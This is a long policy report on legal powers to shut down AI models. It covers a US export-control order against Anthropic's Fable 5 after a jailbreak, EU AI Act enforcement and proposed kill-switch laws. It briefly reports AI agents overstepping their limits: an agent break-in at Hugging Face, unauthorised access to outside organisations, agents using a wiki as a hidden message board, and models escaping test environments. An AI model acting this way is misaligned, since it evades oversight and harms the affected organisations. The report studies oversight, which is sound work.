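Concern about China explains better than the jailbreak why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the administration acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the government had approved for access. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

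The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's warning may therefore have prompted an order that some officials already wanted. Relations were already poor after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models, though a White House official said the dispute was unrelated to the order.

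### Nearly three weeks of talks

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over the weekend after the shutdown. Senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday those talks had ended without agreement, and the controls were still in place.

Press accounts at the time said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Anthropic instead trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also wrongly blocks more requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block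 jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, and the NSA judged Anthropic's work. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had wanted to show it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA decided that those changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more. The White House science office, the Treasury and Cairncross also took part in the technical discussions.

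Neither reviewer was fully independent of the original decision. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and the NSA had reportedly lobbied for controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the government needed to keep the model offline for so long, though CAISI may have thought them strong overall and still wanted this particular weakness fixed.

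Mythos 5 came back first. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to more than 100 US institutions (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the institutions and Anthropic. Although Mythos 5 was the less protected model, Anthropic could restore it sooner because the government could approve its users by name, which was impossible for a product open to the public.

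In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, between 18 and 19 days after it had gone offline. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for more domestic and foreign Glasswing partners, so officials still influenced who could use that model after the formal licence requirement had ended.

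In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic made three commitments:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

The detailed terms are not public. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. It described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so they may go further than Lutnick required.

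Lutnick had final legal authority, since he signed both the order and the letters that relaxed it, but in practice he seems to have needed agreement from others. The heads of several agencies approved the changes one after another before the models returned. In a post quoted by Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that his office had worked to "analyze and approve" the model and to ensure agreement across the government. It isn't clear whether any one agency could have blocked the restart, or whether Trump, who had directed the first call, had to approve it.

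### Evidence, notice, scope, appeal and restart

Congress got few answers about the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. But the letter came barely a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. The government has not published the results, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the tests were.

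The two sides also had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. A government that used such a scale would at least have to say which of these points it disputed. However, companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to write the scale.

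Other parts of the government had no formal chance to object before the order. Kessler said that, unlike licence applications, "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The four House members questioned whether that was enough, since Lutnick had also relied on the Act's section on emerging technologies. They said that section requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies a technology as subject to control. The department may have to skip such steps at first in an emergency, but it could have carried them out in the weeks that followed.

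Customers had no warning. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts did not address a shutdown like this one, which lasted longer than an ordinary outage but not long enough to justify ending the agreement. It recommends that customers add a contractual right to prompt notice of any government action against a model, because they got none from the government's letters.

A narrower order to switch off the affected cybersecurity functions while Anthropic built a fix might have been enough, since the government eventually accepted a classifier that blocked the reported technique. But an export licence controls who may receive a technology, so it was poorly suited to ordering a specific repair. Officials used it as leverage, keeping the whole model offline until they were satisfied with the fix. That approach makes more sense when nobody knows how far a flaw extends, but here Anthropic had the report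 describing it.

Anyone who wanted to challenge the order had to go to court. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel it. Legion was a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the suit. A developer in Anthropic's position has little reason to wait for a judgment when the officials it would be suing can restore its product sooner, so courts may not rule on whether such an order is legal.

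The order contained no date or published criteria for a restart, so it was a withdrawal rather than a pause. The House members asked what standard Anthropic had to meet and who would decide, but Spencer Fane found no defined criteria even in the letter that ended the controls. The decision to run Fable 5 has returned to Anthropic, but in that letter Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, again without a hearing or appeal, if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

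Anthropic objected to the procedure but agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it said this should happen through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Earlier that month, Amodei had similarly proposed mandatory testing and audits, with a government power to block or reverse a deployment if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Under that system, an assessor would have had to examine Amazon's report before the government could act on it. This would have protected Anthropic from a hasty order, but the model would have kept running during the assessment unless the law allowed a short emergency pause.

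## Other powers governments already have to stop a model or keep it running

The US government used export law to take Fable 5 offline because it had no law on AI emergencies. Several other existing powers could also apply to a model. The European Union wrote Article 93 of its AI Act specifically for general-purpose AI, while most of the others come from broader laws on court orders, national emergencies, online services and military supply. The US Defense Production Act might instead force a developer to keep supplying a model that it wants to restrict or withdraw.

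| Power | Who may use it | Trigger | Speed | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Weeks or months; faster for urgent interim measures | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | EU courts |
| US: Executive Order 14409 | Nobody can order a stop | A model has advanced hacking abilities | Review of up to 30 days before release | None | None |
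| US: court injunction | A judge, usually at the request of a state or an injured party | A probable breach of the law and a risk of harm | A day to several months | Punishment for contempt of court | Higher court |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | An emergency that threatens serious damage | Possibly the same day | Up to three months in prison, or a fine | Courts; Parliament can also reject the measure |
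| China: rules on generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | A serious breach, or a refusal to correct one | No fixed time | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | Administrative review or a lawsuit |
| US: Defense Production Act | The president and agencies acting for the president | A need connected with national defence | Hours to weeks | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Commerce Department, then courts |

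### Article 93, step by step

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. It works through its AI Office. The full path from a first conversation to a fine has six steps:

1. The AI Office talks to the developer. The text of the European Commission's *Article 93* allows a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests any measure, but doesn't require one.
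2. The Commission asks for documents and information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
3. It evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
4. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk.
5. It can request that the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
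6. It can fine a developer that does not comply.

A developer can end the process early by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic's commitments to Commerce Secretary Lutnick served a similar purpose after the Fable 5 shutdown, but they were backed by his threat to reimpose export controls.

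For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting back, switching off or disabling systems customers already have. A developer that hosts its own model can do both by cutting off access, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its "request", so the power is stronger than the word suggests. Step 4 depends on an evaluation, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, that clause lets the Commission request the recall of a model that nobody has tested. The Commission would still need good evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a developer can ask the EU's courts to annul them. A measure stays in force during the court case unless the judges suspend it.

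Developers also have the procedural rights in an EU regulation on product checks, according to the recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the authorities act against its product, but in urgent cases they can act first and hear the company afterwards.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Between those dates, EU legislators passed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but left Article 93 unchanged. While the package was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect these powers.

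The AI Office planned to keep relying mainly on informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance talks a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mostly ones not yet in informal contact with the office.

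The Commission took a harder tone in September as more incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. OpenAI had already filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived.

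In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Office followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

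Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders asking for the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. By 24 November the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act's exemption for research and testing extends to models that escape from a testing environment. Even if the Act applies, Article 93 suits such cases poorly because it controls only whether a model is available in the EU. OpenAI's research model was never on the market, so the company could have obeyed a withdrawal request without stopping any agents.

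### Whether Europe could act in an emergency

The ordinary route is too slow for an incident that may be over within hours. Before it can test a model, the Commission has to specify the access it needs and wait for the developer to provide it. The tests also take time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Lawfare cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

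The European Commission created a faster route in July. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

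The Commission can order interim measures without completing an evaluation or observing a waiting period. The same regulation gives a developer at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but that rule applies to fines, not interim measures. The regulation's time limits start on the next working day, so a one-day deadline set on a Friday evening would begin on Monday. The Commission could presumably avoid this delay by making its order effective immediately.

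The main obstacle is that the Commission must first find that the developer appears to have broken the Act, however dangerous the model is. This would have been difficult in the case of the Fable 5 jailbreak, because Anthropic had tested the model and added safeguards, and a flaw in those safeguards does not in itself prove a breach. The Commission would have had to argue that the safeguards fell short of what the Act requires, probably within a day or two and using someone else's report.

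A developer could also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither clause mentions interim bans, and the regulation's recitals do not explain such bans. By contrast, the EU's laws on large online platforms themselves contain the power to order interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction before formal proceedings begin, so the regulation only sets out how to do this urgently. This argument is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it.

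### What Executive Order 14409 creates

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Fable 5. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

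- ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

None of this gives an official the power to stop a model. The framework is based on a model's capabilities before release and has no procedure for an incident involving a model already in use. A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge an unfavourable review.

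The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, however badly the two fitted together as policy.

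### The unpublished testing framework

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of the voluntary safety tests. The White House official who confirmed this did not immediately say which measurements the government would use or how it would report the results. Officials discussed the framework with companies the next day. Those at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

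Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments with limited staff access and detailed logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

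Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. Its main evidence is the use of export controls against Anthropic, which it regards as a threat to every developer of frontier models. It presents the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a sign of the controls' effect. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of the limited release, calling the system a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime.

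The export controls gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree. But the testing framework did not yet exist in June, so the government was able to delay a release without it and could do so again regardless of the framework's terms. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to doing so in secret and without Congress. It wants any such power to be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

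The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the framework may do too little. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find a risk. OpenAI's research models show another gap. The review happens before a model is released to partners, so a company that never plans to release a model has no clear point at which to offer it for review.

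Officials could look for further powers in older statutes. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed these powers in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, two years before the Fable 5 order. They concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

### Court orders

A court can stop a model without any law on AI if a judge is persuaded that the developer is probably breaking the law and that waiting would cause harm. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that OpenAI had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. The suit came four months after the attack, too late to affect that incident, because OpenAI had shut down the research models involved by the end of July. It could affect later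 incidents if it leads to an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) that sets conditions for OpenAI's tests.

Courts can move much faster than this. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side, and hold a fuller hearing within a few weeks. A developer that disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

The wording of a court order can decide whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California's state courts, an order that forbids an activity normally stays in force while the losing side appeals, but an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires someone to take action. A ban on running a model would therefore probably continue, while a requirement to build better monitoring might have no effect until the appeal ended.

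Lack of evidence is a bigger obstacle to an emergency injunction. During the break-in, the alerts and the agents' logs were inside OpenAI, and California's emergency office later said the incident did not have to be reported. A state cannot ask a judge to stop an incident it does not know about. Even with the evidence, a judge would have to decide overnight whether to believe the state's experts or the developer's.

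### Emergency powers in Britain and China

Britain's broadest emergency power is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It allows temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes the disruption of energy supplies, communications and health services, so an attack by AI agents on the power grid could qualify. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch would be dangerous. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing laws are too slow or too weak. The regulations can ban activities and requisition property, so they could plausibly make a data centre in Britain switch off a model. They lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching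 Parliament if it does not approve them, and courts can strike them down. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the model ran on American servers, ministers could probably only cut off British users.

China's regulators have a more routine power over public AI services. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the Interim Measures of 2023, which require services capable of influencing public opinion to register and pass a security assessment. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it commits a serious breach or refuses to correct one, and they can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidance from September 2025 sorts incidents involving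 generative AI into four levels of severity. The guidance calls on providers to monitor their models and act quickly, which leaves the first decision with the company. Zhang and colleagues judge that preparation for AI emergencies remains underdeveloped, because the existing rules mainly concern content and ordinary security. The Interim Measures also cover only services offered to the public, so they would not apply to a model that a company used only internally.

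### Forcing a developer to supply a model

A government that depends on a model may want it to keep running. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump issued a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. If a developer then withdrew one of these models for safety reasons, the agencies would lose a tool they had come to rely on.

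The strongest American power to compel supply comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The president can require a company to accept an order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Several agencies, including the Pentagon, can use the power on the president's behalf. The Act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an order could benefit a power company as well as the army.

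An agency starts by placing a "rated" order, which states its priority and a delivery date. The company normally has up to 15 working days to accept or reject it, but an emergency order can require an answer within hours. Wilful refusal is a crime, and the government can also ask a court to enforce the order. A company can apply to the Commerce Department for an exception and appeal if the department refuses, but it normally has to comply in the meantime. Most of the Act's powers lapse every few years unless Congress renews them.

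Commerce's rules allow a company to reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Both exceptions would matter in a dispute over a model, because an AI developer's usual terms include limits on use, and a developer that has withdrawn a model could say it no longer supplies it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

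In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The military was already running Claude on classified networks, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that let the military use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

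Hegseth gave the company until the evening of Friday 27 February to drop both limits. If it refused, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude, or declare it a supply-chain risk, a designation the government uses to keep suppliers it considers a security danger out of sensitive systems. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

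The government chose to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. About an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. After the deadline, Hegseth announced that he would make the designation. OpenAI agreed its own contract for classified work almost immediately. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic in early March. Because the Pentagon relied on two procurement laws with different routes for appeal, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

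The first court rulings were mixed. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's directive and the designation under one of the laws. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep working with civilian agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts.

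Both rulings were preliminary. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration was still fighting over the designation in federal court in August, after separately using export controls against the company. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June order continued the feud, though a White House official denied any connection.

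### Whether such powers could reverse a safety withdrawal

Nobody has tested whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to remove a company's limits on how its model is used. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to invoke the Act, and the designation restricted the use of Claude instead of compelling Anthropic to supply it. The courts in the dispute had to decide whether the government could punish a company for its limits, not whether it could order them removed.

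The government's case would be strongest if a developer still sold the model to others and refused only the military, because the product would already exist and the disagreement would be about the terms of use. Anthropic could have replied that its two exceptions were among its usual terms of sale, but a court might have doubted this if the company had agreed to different terms with other customers.

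An order to change the model itself would be harder to defend. Developers train some limits into a model, and removing them may take further training and testing. The company could argue that the government was asking for a new product that the company did not supply. It could also argue that forcing it to write different rules for its model violated its right to free speech.

A safety withdrawal falls between these cases. The developer would argue that it no longer supplies the model to anyone. Officials could answer that it supplied the model the week before, still has the weights and could restore the service within hours. The officials' argument would be weaker for a model the developer had never released, because Commerce's rules also let companies reject some orders for things they make only for their own use.

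The Act does not require officials to show that the product is safe, or to consult anyone who could judge whether the developer had good reasons to withdraw it. It also protects companies from liability for damages that result from obeying an order. This protection is fair to a developer that had no choice, but it could weaken the developer's financial reason to resist. Someone harmed by a model that the developer had tried to withdraw might be unable to recover anything from the company.

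A government is most likely to force a restart when a developer has long withdrawn a model from a customer that cannot easily replace it. If the pause lasted only a few hours, the developer would probably finish its checks before officials could prepare an order. Officials might not need an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked, and a developer with large federal contracts might restore a model for the same reason. A court would then have no formal decision to review.

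Two governments could also give the same developer opposite instructions. If the Commission requested a withdrawal while the Pentagon demanded continued supply, the developer could satisfy both by cutting off European customers and serving the American military. But the model would keep running, so Europe would still be exposed if the danger was that the model might escape its developer's control.

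## Proposed laws for emergency shutdown orders

No American or British law gives officials a power designed to stop a dangerous AI model during an incident. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view of the Fable 5 order: the US government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for using it. Members of Congress, advisers to California's governor and British members of Parliament have proposed such powers, but none of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

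### How an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, sets out its procedure in the most detail. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. An order would go through six steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies.
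2. The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred.
3. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down.
4. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation), warns operators and users as far as it can, and confirms that it has complied.
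5. CISA verifies this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work.
6. The Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

Commerce and the intelligence director would only give advice, so neither could block an order. The Secretary would not have to hear from the company before issuing an order or show it the evidence, which was one of Anthropic's main complaints in June. The report to Congress would have no deadline. Customers would be better off than they were when Fable 5 went offline, because the company would have to tell them about the order and how it might affect them. Preserving the weights would keep evidence for investigators and mean a shutdown need not be permanent.

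A company could challenge the order in two places. It could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the petition would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. It could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against government agencies. If the Secretary issued an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the timetable would be:

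| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Company petitions the Secretary | Wednesday 3 March, noon |
| Secretary answers, or the petition fails | Monday 8 March |
| Company asks the D.C. Circuit for review | Friday 30 April |

The bill does not require a company to petition the Secretary before going to court, so the company could do both on the first day. Federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and the bill does not remove that power. Judges would probably hesitate to use it if the government told them that lives were at risk.

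A company that broke these rules could owe up to $20 million a day. CISA would first have to give the company notice and a hearing, so the fine would come too late to force a shutdown within hours. The Secretary could move faster by referring the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order even before the company disobeyed it.

### Gaps in the bill

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". One supporter, Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a wider power in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), saying the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions a credible risk only in its instructions for the rules on what companies must be technically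 able to do. The Secretary could therefore make a company build the means to respond to a credible risk, but could not order the company to use them until an incident had occurred.

The bill narrows this gap by counting some kinds of sabotage, concealment and loss of control as incidents even if they harm nobody. The gap matters most for a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. The sponsors presented the bill as an answer to models with "insufficient guardrails", and cited Fable 5, but the bill's list of incidents does not clearly cover that case. Congress could close the gap by adding imminent incidents to the list.

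The wording that may leave out models kept for internal use could also exclude almost every newly released model. The revenue threshold counts what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model in the incident, a company could not qualify through a new model, which would have earned nothing the year before. That reading could exclude models like Fable 5, which went offline three days after its release.

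A court might reject that reading because it would leave the Secretary powerless during the months when a new model's faults are least known. On a broader reading, a company that qualifies through one product must obey orders about any of its models above the bill's computing threshold. The bill's reference to stopping "a covered technology of such covered entity" gives this reading some support. The bill also requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, considering how companies deploy their models. The Secretary could use such a rule to include internal models expressly. Without such a rule, a developer in OpenAI's position in July could plausibly argue that an order was invalid, though it would have to comply in the meantime.

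The bill requires third-party access through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and publishing weights for download may not count.

Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause would spare a developer any penalty if its shutdown system failed when the order arrived, as long as it repaired the system in that time. Such a failure is realistic, since OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. Forgiving minor faults is reasonable, but this clause could also excuse the failure the bill is meant to prevent.

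The bill also contains little about the harm that a shutdown itself might do. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. Any measure the Secretary orders must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to weigh the effect on hospitals or power companies that use the model.

An order would bind only the company involved in the incident. If several developers' models shared the same fault, the Secretary could stop them all only after a covered incident at each company. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios after the Fable 5 order that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

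The bill's most serious omission is a way to end an order. It sets no expiry date and no standard that a model must meet before it returns. CISA's audit would check only whether the company had obeyed the order. A developer that found the cause in the third week would have missed the 48-hour deadline for a petition, and the appeals court would be reviewing whether the order was lawful, not whether the repair worked. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order at any time but would have no duty to consider a request to do so, so the company would have to negotiate the model's return, as Anthropic did in June. An order that lapsed after a fixed period unless the Secretary renewed it on new evidence would avoid this.

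Under the bill, the Secretary could order a shutdown while the company's engineers were already containing the incident, or after they had finished. The text does not require the developer's own controls to have failed first, although some summaries say it does. Successful containment would affect only what counted as proportionate, since a less immediate danger should justify a milder measure.

### The bill's prospects and its rivals in Congress

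The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post and will control the chamber.

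President Trump's view of the bill is uncertain. In April a Fox Business interviewer asked him whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and he answered that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). That answer does not commit him to signing this bill. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have a shutdown capability. The poll is weak evidence that voters want the Homeland Security Secretary to decide when to use it.

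Other members of Congress have proposed different powers:

- Three House members from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, it includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Those words could cover a danger that has not yet led to an incident.
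- Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September. Their draft would also override state AI laws.
- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary federal review of new models with a mandatory one by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

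The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on the oversight of frontier AI, could limit what states do. Its original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. According to a summary that Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published on 19 November, the bill would instead let states keep laws that protect the public better than the federal one. Lieu also opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further. The outcome matters most to California, which is considering its own shutdown power.

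### California's recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch in 2024, then revived the idea by executive order in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. A state agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives reports of AI incidents. The main proposals, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would require developers to prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Any court review would take place after the model went offline.

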